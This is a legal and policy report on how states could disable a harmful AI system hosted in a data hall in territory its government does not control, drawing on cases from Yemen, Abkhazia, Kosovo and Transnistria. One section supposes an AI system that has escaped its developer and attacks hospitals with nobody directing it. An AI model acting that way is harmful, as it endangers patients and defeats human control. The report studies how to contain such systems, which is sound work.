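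The recognised government took almost four years to set up its own provider, AdenNet, in Aden, and AdenNet remained small. CircleID's *Escalating War in Yemen Dividing Country's Internet* (2018) reported that the front line had become visible in the global routing table, with YemenNet on one side and AdenNet on the other. Alhurra's *Starlink and Yemen’s Digital Sovereignty* reports that the Houthis still control the main mobile operators and TeleYemen, the international gateway, and can cut service to government-held areas. In September 2025 the Houthis blocked a news site based in government-held Marib for users across the country, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Yemen’s Houthi rebels block access to independent news platform* (2025). The New Arab's *How Houthis control Yemen's key digital infrastructure* notes that customers in government areas also pay a Houthi "war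 effort tax" on their telecoms bills.

So Yemen's recognised government might need the Houthis' cooperation to disconnect a server in its own territory. Its means of acting in Houthi-held territory have been blunt. In January 2020, after a damaged submarine cable had cut most of the country's internet capacity, it allegedly ordered a backup link from Djibouti disconnected (Internet Society's *Internet suspended in Yemen*). In January 2022, its Saudi-led allies bombed a telecoms site in Hodeida, and the whole country went offline, as Dawn reported.

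Satellite internet could keep a data hall online after someone cut its cables. Yemen's recognised government began talks with the American company Starlink in 2021, signed a contract in January 2024 and got service that September. The contract lets the government block websites and intercept traffic. In Houthi areas the authorities confiscate the dishes, but Alhurra reports a thriving black market.

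### Cryptocurrency mining in Abkhazia and northern Kosovo

There is more evidence about cryptocurrency mining in such territories than about AI. Miners run specialised computers day and night to earn digital coins, so they look for cheap electricity and officials who will leave them alone.

Abkhazia broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s. Russia recognises it as a state, but nearly all other countries regard it as part of Georgia. Its authorities banned cryptocurrency mining and the import of mining machines in 2018, and had seized 6,000 machines by 2021, according to Digital Money Box's *Abkhazia Seizes 6,000 Mining Devices but Fails to Disrupt Crypto Mining*. At some point they also briefly legalised mining, which encouraged people to buy equipment that they then kept running.

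Abkhazia's security forces continued to seize cryptocurrency mining machines in 2023. In February they took more than a thousand in three weeks, including 171 from a car repair shop near the power company's headquarters (JAMnews' *Energy crisis in Abkhazia* (2023)). Over the whole year they inspected 1,141 addresses and took 3,284 machines (Abkhaz World's *Over 600 Crypto Mining Devices Seized in Abkhazia Since Start of 2024* (2024)). They found another 2,059 in 2024, according to the energy minister, Dzhansukh Nanba, who conceded that consumption data showed mining was still taking place (Caucasus Watch's *Separatist Abkhazia Strengthens Fight Against Cryptocurrency Mining* (2025)).

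JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"* reports that, as of early 2025, the authorities could punish only illegal connections to the public grid, so anyone with a small hydroelectric plant could mine freely. Criminal penalties began at 300 kilowatts, and the interior minister complained that whenever police found a farm that large, several owners each claimed a share below the limit. Officials needed a court order to destroy the machines, and their warehouse was full. The article also reports that a member of parliament shot a colleague dead in an argument over whether to allow mining at small hydroelectric plants. The data hall in the example would also reach the 300-kilowatt limit, so its tenant could try dividing the ownership in the same way.

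The load removed by the seizures is hard to estimate. A later energy minister, Batal Mushba, said that Abkhazia's total consumption fell from almost 3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2022, the peak of mining, to almost 2.1 billion by December 2025 (Caucasian Knot's *The Abkhaz authorities announced the introduction of preferential electricity tariffs* (2025)), a fall of about 30%. But Georgia's regulator puts 2025 consumption at 2.48 billion, according to BM.ge's *Abkhazia Received 43% of Enguri and Vardnili Hydropower Output in 2025* (2026), which would make the fall about 17%. Weather and blackouts also affect the total.

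Estimates of the mining that remained are rougher still. According to Cryptonewz's *Abkhazia Says It Has Shut Down ‘All Large Crypto Mining Farms’*, which repeats another outlet's report, Nanba said that no large farms were left but that miners still used 40 to 45 megawatts. JAMnews' *If cryptocurrency mining isn't stopped, Abkhazia will sink into darkness* quotes the head of the power company as putting the figure at 350 million kilowatt-hours. Spread over a year, that is 40 megawatts, so the two estimates agree. Forty megawatts would run between 65 and 135 data halls like the one in the example.

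Abkhazia has since banned the import and use of mining machines until the end of 2026. Early that year, police found 49 of them in a barn, drawing about 162 kilowatts through an illegally connected industrial transformer (Caucasian Knot's *A mining farm was discovered in Abkhazia* (2026)). In September, eight years after the first ban, they found 45 more, all running, on a private property in another village (Apsnypress' *45 майнинг-аппаратов изъяли в в селе Пакуашь* (2026)). Many residents think the authorities know who owns the big farms and leave them alone, so the bans may have failed partly because the authorities are unwilling to enforce them.

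Kosovo and Serbia dispute which of them governs northern Kosovo. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and more than 110 countries recognise it, but Serbia does not. After the 1999 war, four Serb-majority municipalities in the north did not pay for electricity, which cost Kosovo about €12 million a year. Prishtina Insight's *In North Kosovo, Mining for Bitcoin on Free Electricity* reports that this led people to run so many mining machines that residents of one village had voltage problems.

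Kosovo's government banned cryptocurrency mining in January 2022, during a power shortage. Police had seized nearly 430 machines by 12 January (RFE/RL). In April 2023 they seized 194 more in the north (bne IntelliNews, *Kosovo seizes nearly 200 crypto mining devices in Serb-majority north*). Some miners had therefore carried on for at least 15 months after the ban.

Electricity consumption in the four municipalities rose from 267 gigawatt-hours in 2017 to 372 in 2021, according to Bitcoinist. The Energy Regulatory Office's *Annual Report 2025* gives a figure of 275 for 2025. That is 26% lower than in 2021 and close to the level before the boom, though neither source separates mining from heating and other uses.

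Billing for electricity may have done as much as the police. Under a 2022 road map, Kosovo's regulator licensed Elektrosever, a subsidiary of Serbia's national energy company, to supply the north (United Nations (2022)). Both governments could accept Elektrosever because it was Serbian-owned but held a Kosovo licence. The timetable allowed 100 days, but billing started only in early 2024. Periskopi's *Residents in the north spent over 8m euros in electricity* reports that customers used €8 million of electricity in the first seven months and paid about €600,000. By 2025 Elektrosever was billing about 61% of the power used. The arrangement worked without settling who owned the territory, but it took effect far too slowly to be useful in an emergency.

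### How AI servers differ from mining machines

A miner in Abkhazia told JAMnews that his machine cost $1,500 and used 3.5 kilowatts. An AI chip for data centers has typically cost around $30,000 in recent years and uses one to two kilowatts with its cooling. AI equipment therefore costs roughly 35 to 70 times as much per kilowatt, and the 300 chips in the example would cost about $9 million. Few people would put equipment that expensive in a barn on a grid with six-hour blackouts. Anyone who did would probably have protection from someone powerful, making a police raid less likely.

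Cryptocurrency mining machines tolerate heat, dust and power cuts, and a miner who loses power loses only some income. AI servers need steadier power and much better cooling, so they need a proper building with visible equipment outside. Poor breakaway regions have few such buildings, which makes a search for AI servers easier.

Bandwidth is less of an obstacle than one might expect, because a trained model that reads web pages and sends commands needs only an ordinary business connection. The largest transfer is the model itself, and a 500-gigabyte model would take about 11 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second.

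The difficulty of obtaining advanced chips is probably the main obstacle to running AI in these places. A handful of companies design nearly all of these chips, the United States restricts their export, and American and European sanctions cover Crimea. But Abkhazia's import ban did not keep out cryptocurrency mining machines, and in the Megaspeed affair in Malaysia, chips allegedly reached restricted users through rented data halls. Export controls therefore make a data hall in occupied territory less likely but do not rule it out.

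The campaigns against mining also had an easier aim, since police who seize two-thirds of the mining machines remove much of the strain on the grid. Seizing the same share of servers may achieve very little if a copy of the harmful AI system keeps running on the rest.

### Who answers for territory outside the government's control

Under international law, a state that intrudes on another's territory is still responsible for what it does there. South Africa stayed in Namibia after the United Nations had ended its mandate to govern there. In a 1971 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that South Africa's presence was illegal and that it was still responsible for its actions. The court wrote that the basis of a state's liability for acts affecting other states is "physical control of a territory, and not sovereignty or legitimacy of title". Advisory opinions do not bind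 states, but lawyers widely rely on this passage. On that reasoning, if the data hall were in Crimea, Russia would have to prevent the harm to foreign hospitals.

Article 43 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 also requires an occupying power to take all the measures it can to restore and ensure public order and safety, and to respect the laws already in force unless absolutely prevented. In 2005 the International Court of Justice found that Uganda had breached Article 43 in Ituri, a district of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, partly by failing to restrain rebel groups that acted on their own account. An occupier therefore could not excuse itself by saying that a private tenant ran the servers. But Article 43 mainly protects the people of the occupied territory, so foreign victims would do better to rely on the Namibia principle.

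The government that lost the territory keeps some obligations too. The leading case is *Ilaşcu and Others v. Moldova and Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2004. A Transnistrian court had convicted four men in 1993 and sentenced one of them, Ilie Ilaşcu, to death. The European Court held Russia responsible because the separatist administration survived through Russian military, economic and political support. It also held that Moldova, which had no control over Transnistria, still had to take the diplomatic, economic, judicial and other measures in its power to protect the prisoners' rights. By a majority, the Court found that Moldova had not done enough after May 2001.

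*Ilaşcu* concerned people inside Moldova's borders, so it applies to hospitals abroad only by analogy. But its reasoning fits every state's duty to act against harm leaving its territory. A government in Moldova's position could pass on warnings, hand over old building and company records, press the state backing the separatists, and permit others to act. These efforts would not have to succeed. In *Catan* (2012), a case about Transnistrian schools, the same court found that Moldova had done what it could and that Russia alone was responsible.

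These rules work less well if no state controls the territory. The Houthis govern Sanaa, but they are not a state, and no international court has found that Iran, which arms them, controls them. Under international law, Yemen would be responsible for their conduct if they became its government, but that would be too late for anyone who needs a server shut down urgently.

### Whom an outside state should ask

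| | What it can offer | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised government | Permission that other states accept; company and property records from before it lost control | Access to the building, the substation and often the network |
| De facto authority | Police, a local utility and a network operator on the spot | The standing to consent on the host state's behalf |
| Occupying power | The same local means, plus an army and its own national carriers; a legal duty to keep order | Sovereignty, so its permission for a third state to enter is doubtful |

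A recognised government usually keeps its right to consent to foreign action on territory it has lost. In March 2015, as the Houthis advanced on Aden, Yemen's president, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, asked Gulf states to intervene. Air strikes began within days, and the Security Council afterwards reaffirmed Hadi's legitimacy. Foreign navies off Somalia also relied on the agreement of a transitional government that held little of the country. Some lawyers doubt that a government can invite foreign armies in after losing its capital, but permission for a few engineers to disconnect servers should be less controversial.

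States sometimes disagree about which government to recognise in a territory. To shut down AI systems in a data hall in northern Kosovo, states that recognise Kosovo would ask Pristina, while those that don't would ask Belgrade. The electricity road map suggests that it is better to get both governments to approve the same technical step, each for its own reasons.

Governments are often reluctant to approach the de facto authorities who control the building, because dealing with them might imply recognition. In March 2014 the UN General Assembly called on states to avoid any dealings that might be interpreted as recognising a change in Crimea's status. The worry is reasonable, because de facto authorities badly want recognition and would probably publish a foreign ministry's letter immediately. One letter is little evidence of recognition, but years of agreements and official visits can make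 a separatist ministry look like the ministry of a recognised state.

International law allows some practical dealings with armed groups and unrecognised authorities without changing their legal status. Common Article 3 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions encourages the parties to a civil war to make special agreements, and provides that this does not affect their legal status. The Red Cross has negotiated with armed groups on that basis for decades. In its Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice said that non-recognition should not deprive the inhabitants of the benefits of international cooperation, and that other states could accept the registration of births, deaths and marriages. In *Ilaşcu*, the European Court of Human Rights did not treat Moldova's practical cooperation with the Transnistrian authorities, on matters such as telephone links, as support for the separatists.

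Technical cooperation with unrecognised authorities goes further. Georgia and Abkhazia have shared the output of the Enguri hydroelectric plant since the 1990s under an informal arrangement, although Georgia regards the Abkhaz authorities as illegitimate. In Yemen, the United Nations dealt with the Houthis over the *Safer*, a decaying tanker holding more than a million barrels of oil. Both the recognised government and the Houthis asked for help in March 2018. The UN signed a memorandum with the Houthis in March 2022 and finished pumping out the oil in August 2023. Nobody treated these dealings as recognition. The process took almost five and a half years from the request, partly because the Houthis kept reopening the terms and partly because the money was slow to arrive.

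On balance, the fear of implying recognition is a weak reason to withhold an urgent, narrow request, though it is a better reason to avoid a standing agreement or gifts of equipment. Other laws may matter more in practice. For example, the United States has listed the Houthis as a foreign terrorist organisation since March 2025, so an American engineer who trained Houthi staff to isolate a server could face prosecution.

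The outside state should immediately contact the recognised government about the data hall, ask for written consent to technical measures, and explain whom else it is about to call. It need not wait for an answer before warning the people who can act, since asking someone to stop a harmful system does not require anyone's consent. The landlord and the network operator are good first contacts, because a call from one company's engineers to another's raises no question of recognition. In Transnistria that would mean calling Interdnestrcom. In Crimea the hall's traffic would probably pass through Rostelecom or Fiord. A request to Moscow could refer to "the authority in control of the building" and state that the request does not affect Crimea's status.

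If the de facto authority agrees, it could cut the power within hours. Confirming that the system has stopped would be harder. Foreign experts would need the recognised government's permission to enter the country and a promise of safe passage from the de facto authority, which may not keep it. The Houthis, for example, have detained dozens of UN employees. Many governments would probably settle for photographs of the disconnected racks and watch the network for signs that the system had started again.

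## What international law allows when the host state cannot act

A foreign state that sends people into the data hall without the host government's permission, or hacks into the servers to shut them down, probably violates the host state's sovereignty. It would need a legal basis, and the main candidates are countermeasures, the plea of necessity and self-defence. Countermeasures are available only against a state that has breached an international obligation, so their use here depends on what the host state owes to other states.

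A state needs no special legal basis for pressure that is unfriendly but breaks no obligation, such as expelling diplomats. Lawyers call this retorsion. The American blacklisting of Speedmatrix, after which a data-center operator in Malaysia dropped the company, was arguably an example. But blacklisting is of little use against a tenant that does not fear it.

### What a state owes once it knows of the harm

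Lawyers use the term "due diligence" for a state's duty to act against harm leaving its territory. The best-known statement of this duty comes from the first case the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided, *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. But experts who visited the coast concluded that Albanian lookouts must have noticed the minelaying, and the ICJ inferred that Albania's government knew. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory in ways "contrary to the rights of other States".

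The judges accepted that Albania might not have had time to warn all shipping if someone had laid the mines the night before. But lookouts had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, in time to warn them, and "nothing was attempted". The judges therefore held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, which would have been easy. They did not have to decide whether a state is responsible when it tries hard and fails.

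The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding restatement of the law by an international group of experts, applies the duty to computer networks. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence over its territory and over infrastructure that its government controls. Rule 7 requires it to take all feasible measures to end cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. The duty begins when the state knows of the operation, so a credible warning from a foreign government would normally trigger it. The state does not have to monitor every network.

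States disagree about whether this duty is binding in cyberspace. *Due diligence*, a page of national positions collected by the NATO-affiliated research center CCDCOE, lists Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands among the states that consider it binding. The African Union took the same view in 2024. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to establish a general obligation, but also said that a state notified of harmful activity "must take reasonable steps" to address it. Britain and Israel treat due diligence as a voluntary norm, and New Zealand is not yet convinced that it is law.

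Israel argues that the duty developed in environmental law, where a government usually oversees the polluting plant, whereas networks are mostly private and decentralised. This argument is reasonable for malicious traffic that passes through a country in milliseconds, but less persuasive for a data hall, which, like a polluting plant, is a fixed building with a landlord and an electricity supplier.

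The disagreement affects victim states as well as host states. If the hospitals under attack were American, the US government could not easily accuse the host of breaching a duty that the United States does not accept as binding.

The International Law Commission, the United Nations (UN) body that drafts statements of international law, may eventually settle some of this, though probably not for years. It took up due diligence in 2025. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that Penelope Ridings acknowledges in the first study that the duty's legal character is unclear. According to *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal* (2026), a previous attempt by the International Law Association, a private body, ended because its study group could not find a workable method.

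### How capacity changes the duty

Most states that accept the duty say it depends on what a state is able to do. The African Union's position, which covers Kenya, requires measures that are feasible "to the extent of a State's capacity". Ireland says that what is feasible depends on factors including the state's capacity, the seriousness of the operation and how much the state knows. In statements collected by CCDCOE, Italy and the Czech Republic go further and say that a state that makes its best efforts is not responsible if the attack continues.

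Japan regards the duty as binding but says its outer limit is unclear. It would judge each case by how serious the operation is and how much the host can influence the people behind it. Japan cites an 1872 arbitration about the *Alabama*, a warship built in Britain for the Confederacy, in which the tribunal held that a neutral state's diligence must be proportionate to the danger. A government with few resources might therefore owe more effort in the data-hall case, where hospitals are at risk, than over a spam operation.

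Canada would probably not blame a state with limited technology for failing to detect malicious activity, but would expect it to respond once it knew. In the data-hall case, the host state knows about the activity, so it could at least telephone the landlord, ask the carriers and the electricity company for help, and tell the victims what it has found.

Costa Rica comes close to saying that a government can be at fault for never having built the capacity to act. It expects states to take basic protective measures in line with their capabilities, such as cybercrime laws, an incident response team and national contact points. On this view, a fairly rich state that had never passed a cybercrime law might be in breach. But Norway sees no general obligation to prevent cyber operations. And because Costa Rica's standard depends on a state's capabilities, it would require little of the poorest governments.

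Oyarzábal argued in the International Law Commission in July 2026 that a state's duty should depend partly on its ability, without becoming entirely relative. Oyarzábal also raised the role of international cooperation when a state cannot meet the duty alone.

### Why there may be no ground for countermeasures

Suppose the host government does everything it can. It reads the warning, calls the landlord, asks the carriers to disconnect the site, and sends police, but an armed group turns them back at a checkpoint. The host has then arguably done nothing wrong to the countries whose hospitals are under attack. It has met its duty to take feasible measures, and the break-ins are not its acts, because the tenant is a private company that takes no instructions from it.

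A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that an injured state takes to make a wrongdoing state comply with its obligations. If the host has committed no wrong, the injured states cannot take countermeasures against it. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) reach this result in *The Plea of Necessity* for a very similar case, in which private hackers operate from a state that can do nothing to stop them. Injured states can therefore take countermeasures against a host whose capable police refuse to act, but not against one that has no police in the district. This seems fair to a host that cannot act, although it does not help the hospitals.

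Countermeasures are also meant to persuade a state to meet its obligations, so they do not help when the state is unable to meet them. Freezing a government's assets may persuade it to send its police, but only if it has police available.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that the host has done everything feasible, because it could almost always accept foreign help. Arimatsu and Schmitt, following the *Tallinn Manual*, say that a host has no obligation to accept such help, but Estonia lists accepting assistance among the actions that due diligence could include. Estonia's approach seems better for help that places almost no burden on the host, such as a video call with an engineer who can identify the right racks. It is harder to call admitting a foreign police unit a feasible measure, because a government may have good reasons to refuse.

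Under the reasoning of *Ilaşcu*, a host state that can take only some of the steps needed for a shutdown may also breach its duty by failing to take them. A government that could have called the landlord but did not would then be in breach. Other states could use countermeasures to press it to make the call, but the breach would not necessarily entitle them to enter the hall.

Even when a breach is clear, countermeasures have to be roughly equivalent to the harm suffered and, as far as possible, reversible. Arimatsu and Schmitt point out that a state might be unable to use an effective way to end an attack because the effects would be excessive compared with the harm. For example, shutting off an entire data center to stop a few hospital break-ins could be excessive if a national bank kept its records there. Erasing the only copy of the tenant's files would be hard to defend as reversible,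 but suspending the servers would be easier to defend.

The ICJ ruled that Britain violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping Albanian waters for mines without consent after the Corfu explosions. Britain had announced the sweep, and on 31 October Albania refused consent for any sweep in its waters. The Royal Navy went ahead on 12 and 13 November, three weeks after the explosions, with an aircraft carrier nearby. Britain argued that it had to secure the evidence before someone removed it. The ICJ rejected this argument and warned that a right to intervene in this way would by its nature be "reserved for the most powerful States". It treated Albania's complete failure to do its duty only as an extenuating circumstance.

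The violation had few consequences for Britain. Albania asked for a declaration, not money, and the judgment came almost two and a half years after the sweep. Britain also used the mines its navy found as evidence in its successful claim. A government facing a dangerous AI system might reasonably conclude that it could act first and accept a similar rebuke later. But the host could respond to an unlawful entry with countermeasures, and would have less reason to cooperate the next time.

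### The proposal to aim countermeasures at the non-state actor

*Police Your Own* (Strasberg and Gherezghiher, 2025), written in a personal capacity by two lawyers at the US Marine Corps' cyber command, proposes a way to act when the host state has not breached international law. The paper is mainly about collective countermeasures, which one state takes on behalf of another. A small country whose hospitals are under attack may have no one who can disable a foreign server, so it would want a stronger ally to do it.

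States are divided on whether collective countermeasures are lawful. France and Canada do not accept them. In 2019 Estonia became the first state to endorse them, and Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland and Poland have since supported them in some form. Denmark, New Zealand and Britain are open to the idea. Opponents rely on *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), in which the ICJ rejected countermeasures by a third state. Supporters reply that the case involved force and that the supposed victims had not asked for help.

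Under Strasberg and Gherezghiher's four-part test, the assisting state considers whether the injured state consents, whether outside help is necessary, what result the action should achieve, and whether the action complies with the ordinary law of countermeasures. If a private group is responsible, the assisting state acts against the host when the host is unwilling to stop the group, and directly against the group when the host is unable to. They argue that acting directly against the group is lawful because an unable host "would be in breach of its due diligence obligation to control its territory".

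This does not fit well with the rest of their argument. They describe due diligence as an obligation of conduct, meaning that a state must make the required effort but need not succeed. A host state that made the effort but could not succeed has met that obligation. It would be in breach only if the law required success, and states repeatedly deny that it does in the national positions collected by CCDCOE. The passage of the *Tallinn Manual* that they cite for their view refers to a state that has "wrongfully failed" to control a private firm, and a failure due to incapacity may not be wrongful.

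Targeting the group does not solve the problem either. Hacking the data hall would infringe the host's sovereignty, whoever owned the servers, so in law it would still be a measure against the host and could be justified only by a wrong the host had committed. Strasberg and Gherezghiher's own test requires a prior breach and a responsible target.

They also derive due diligence from the ban on aggression, a duty every state owes to the international community as a whole, and argue that any state may therefore respond to a breach. This argument fits the data hall case poorly, because aggression is a state's use of armed force, which is very different from a private company's software breaking into a payment firm. The International Law Commission's articles let other states demand an end to breaches of such community-wide obligations, but the Commission deliberately left open whether those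 states may take countermeasures.

Strasberg and Gherezghiher concede that countermeasures against non-state actors are controversial, and they ask whether most states would find them "palatable". They also accept that due diligence is not fully established as customary law, that states interpret the law differently, and that multinational technology companies make it hard to say what counts as a state's territory in cyberspace. Their strongest argument is that if allies may help only against an armed attack, a weak state has an incentive to exaggerate an incident so that it sounds like one.

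Making a host state automatically liable when it cannot act would have bad effects of its own. Poor states would often become what *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, calls "response proxies", entities that bear the response because the real culprit is out of reach. Some of these states might prefer not to know what was running in their data centers.

### The plea of necessity

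A state can plead necessity without showing that anyone is at fault. The plea excuses a breach of an obligation when the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and the ICJ has accepted that the plea is part of customary law. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have said that it can apply to cyber operations.

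Necessity responds to a danger, so a state can invoke it even when the host has done nothing wrong. Arimatsu and Schmitt apply it to private hackers operating from a state that has done all it can to stop them, a case in which countermeasures are unavailable. The victim state may still act against the hackers if it meets all of necessity's strict conditions.

The victim state must be protecting an **essential interest**, meaning something of fundamental importance such as health care, drinking water, electricity or the economy as a whole. An official label of "critical infrastructure" does not settle whether an interest is essential. A national hospital system would qualify, but a single payment firm might not.

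**Grave and imminent peril.** The danger must be real, judged on the evidence reasonably available, and severe enough to damage the interest fundamentally. The *Tallinn Manual* describes this as destroying the interest or leaving it largely dysfunctional. Germany would accept a less severe threat if the interest is more important. The harm need not be physical. A state may act while an attack is under way, or against a more distant peril if the harm is sufficiently certain and the last chance to prevent it is about to pass.

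**The act must be the only way to protect the interest at stake.** A plea of necessity fails if the state had a lawful alternative, even a more expensive or less convenient one. If several unlawful options would work about equally well, the state must choose the one that does the least harm to others. It need not be certain of success, but it should act as a reasonable state would. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that a victim state must also accept another state's offer of lawful help, though a minority thought it need consider only its own capabilities.

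A victim state cannot rely on necessity if its action would seriously harm another state's essential interests, even if the victim faces a much greater danger. For example, it could not use necessity to justify cutting a power line that feeds both the harmful system and the host country's hospitals. Disabling only the tenant's 300 chips would be much easier to justify, if someone could identify them.

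A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, or if the obligation it wants to breach rules out that plea. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that its experts disagreed on whether necessity may ever justify force. Some thought only self-defence or Security Council authorisation could. Others worried that this might leave a state with no remedy, especially since permanently disabling a computer may itself count as force.

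It is also uncertain whether an ally could act for the victim. If necessity makes the act lawful, other states should be able to help, but if it only excuses the victim, a helper could still be responsible for its own part. Arimatsu and Schmitt note that the International Law Commission's commentary does not settle this. A country without skilled hackers may be unable to make practical use of the plea unless an ally can act for it.

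States rarely succeed in court with a plea of necessity. The ICJ rejected Hungary's in a 1997 dispute over a dam on the Danube, and Israel's in a 2004 advisory opinion on the wall in the occupied Palestinian territory. The example usually cited in the plea's favour is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall on 18 March 1967. Britain tried other ways to limit the spill, then began bombing the ship on 28 March to burn the remaining oil. No state objected. But the wreck lay in international waters, so Britain did not have to enter another state's territory. The need to try other methods first also helps to explain why the bombing began ten days after the accident.

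### Force against a host that is "unwilling or unable"

Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state use force in self-defence after an armed attack. Some governments claim that this right covers attacks by private groups abroad if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Ashley Deeks, an American legal scholar, has proposed six factors for judging whether a host state meets that test. Unlike a plea of necessity, this claim openly involves using force on the territory of a state that may not have attacked anyone.

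In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that only the most grave uses of force count as an "armed attack", though the United States considers any unlawful use of force sufficient. Cyber operations that kill people or destroy equipment could qualify, but it is less clear whether serious disruption without physical damage could. When Arimatsu and Schmitt wrote, only France had openly said that it could, and no state had yet invoked self-defence in response to a cyber operation. Break-ins that expose hospital records would almost certainly not qualify, but switching off ventilators and killing many patients might.

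Private groups can now do as much damage as some armies. *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine* (Blum and Goldberg, 2022) reports that the doctrine's supporters therefore think it immoral and impractical to deny a victim self-defence merely because no government ordered the attack. Some derive the doctrine from the requirement that defensive force be necessary, since force is unnecessary if the host state can and will stop the attackers. Others trace it to the law of neutrality, under which a neutral state must stop warring parties from using its territory. As evidence of state practice, they note that American governments have made this argument since at least the 1970s, and Blum and Goldberg count at least ten countries that openly endorse the doctrine.

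Opponents answer that about ten countries, several of them militarily powerful, cannot create an exception to a rule that protects everyone. They read the Charter's ban on force broadly and its exceptions narrowly, so that only an attack attributable to a state would justify force on its territory. The ICJ seemed uncomfortable with a wider reading in 2004 and 2005. Opponents want victim states to use diplomacy, police cooperation or the Security Council instead of force. France rejects the doctrine for cyberattacks even when the host state cannot prevent them.

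Another worry is how far the doctrine would extend. Blum and Goldberg ask whether a state that may kill a terrorist abroad because the host cannot arrest him may also bomb a foreign chemical plant that threatens an environmental disaster. A data center running a dangerous AI system is an obvious next target, and a powerful state would be judging both how dangerous the system is and whether the host is unable to act. The objection is strong, at least where the harm is below the level of mass death.

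Blum and Goldberg think a narrow version of the doctrine is defensible, but they base the right to enter the host's territory on necessity. They draw on Anglo-American private law, which lets people enter someone else's land in an emergency but makes them pay for the damage they cause. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a ship's crew kept their vessel tied to a dock during a storm. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock.

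By the same reasoning, a state that enters an unable host's territory would owe compensation for damage to anything other than its legitimate target, and perhaps for the intrusion itself. An unwilling host would lose all or part of its claim because it helped create the emergency. In the data-hall case, the victim would pay for the landlord's broken doors and the other tenants' losses. Blum and Goldberg admit that these positions are new to international law.

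The proposal gives states a reason to distinguish inability from unwillingness, which most writing on the doctrine treats as interchangeable. It might also make states more careful about what they destroy. But it would reward a host for claiming to be unable to act, and rich states could treat compensation as the price of entry. It would probably work best as a promise made in advance, when a host is deciding whether to let foreign engineers in.

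### When no one directs the AI system

The tenant in the example is a company that someone could sue or sanction. Suppose instead that the tenant has gone bankrupt, but its account is still paid up and the system is choosing its own targets, with no person or group directing the attacks.

Due diligence would still apply fairly well to an AI system that no one directs. In *Corfu Channel*, the court did not need to know who had laid the mines, and no one had to direct them when a ship arrived. The Dutch government similarly says that if an attack on the Netherlands uses servers in another country, it may ask that country to shut them down, whether or not any state is responsible for the attack. Japan's test would need some adjustment because it considers the host state's capacity to influence the people conducting an attack. Here, it would consider the state's capacity to influence the landlord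 and the server company.

Countermeasures against a host state that had neglected its duty would work as before. Strasberg and Gherezghiher's version would make even less sense, because an AI system has no obligations under international law that it could be made to meet. Disabling the servers might end the harm, but it would not induce anyone to obey the law.

Self-defence also becomes more doubtful, since an armed attack normally has an attacker. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the ICJ gave weight to the lack of proof that Iran had laid a mine with the specific intention of harming a particular ship. That reasoning would be difficult to apply to an AI system that no one had told to attack. Some governments would probably argue that the scale of the harm matters more than anyone's intention, and they might win support if enough people had died.

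Necessity fits best, because it has always covered dangers that nobody intended, such as an oil spill. The condition that the state must not have contributed to the situation could cause trouble. If the system had escaped from an American developer, other countries might say that the United States had contributed by regulating the developer poorly. The International Law Commission's commentary requires a substantial contribution, so a private company's mistake would probably not be enough, but it might be enough if the government had ignored repeated official warnings.

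### The legal bases applied to the data hall

| Basis | What the acting state must show | What it permits | Where it most likely fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | The host knows of serious harm from the hall and has a feasible way to reduce it | Demanding that the host act, and holding it responsible if it does not | The host has already done what it can |
| Countermeasures against the host | The host has breached an obligation | Proportionate and, where possible, reversible pressure without force | An unable host may have breached nothing |
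| Countermeasures against the tenant (Strasberg and Gherezghiher) | The host is in breach, outside help is needed, and the victim consents | Disabling the tenant's servers, possibly by an ally | The breach is doubtful, and countermeasures are meant for states |
| Plea of necessity | Hospitals face grave and imminent peril, and no lawful method would work | The least harmful act that would stop the system | A carrier or landlord could stop it lawfully, or the act would cripple the host's own essential services |
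| Self-defence under "unwilling or unable" | The harm amounts to an armed attack, and the host cannot or will not stop it | Necessary and proportionate force | Break-ins are not grave enough, and many states reject the doctrine |

A remote operation that suspended the tenant's 300 chips and left the other customers alone would have the best chance of qualifying as necessity. The victim state would first have to find out whether the landlord, the server company, the carriers or another government could lawfully stop the system. It could contact them all at once and, if patients were in danger, give them only hours to respond. It should also record each refusal, because it would later have to show that it had no other way to stop the system.

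## Telling real inability from pretence

The government hosting the data hall might answer the foreign warning by saying that it wants the system stopped but cannot stop it. If that is true, other states should send engineers, advice or money, because pressure would only make the government weaker and less cooperative. If it is false, pressure would work better, because help would waste days and might let the tenant learn what the victims know. The truth of the claim also affects whether other states may lawfully take countermeasures.

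A government that cannot shut down AI systems on its territory and one that only pretends it cannot would probably tell other states the same thing. A government has reasons to pretend, because inability sounds better than refusal, is hard for outsiders to disprove, and may bring in free equipment.

Many governments are also partly unable and partly unwilling to act. Malaysia's trade minister saw no law under which to investigate Speedmatrix, but the United States' blacklisting of the company gave officials a new reason to act, and they found a way without any change in the law. Elsewhere, a government might be able to clear the road to a data hall only by restarting a civil war.

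It is more useful to assess each step of the shutdown separately than to judge the government as a whole, because a government might really be unable to enter the data hall but unwilling to hand over the lease.

### Deeks's six factors

Ashley Deeks designed the six factors for states considering force against armed groups abroad, but they are useful even when nobody is considering force. Strasberg and Gherezghiher list them as Deeks set them out in 2012. The victim state should:

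1. seek the host's consent or cooperation before acting alone
2. consider the nature of the threat
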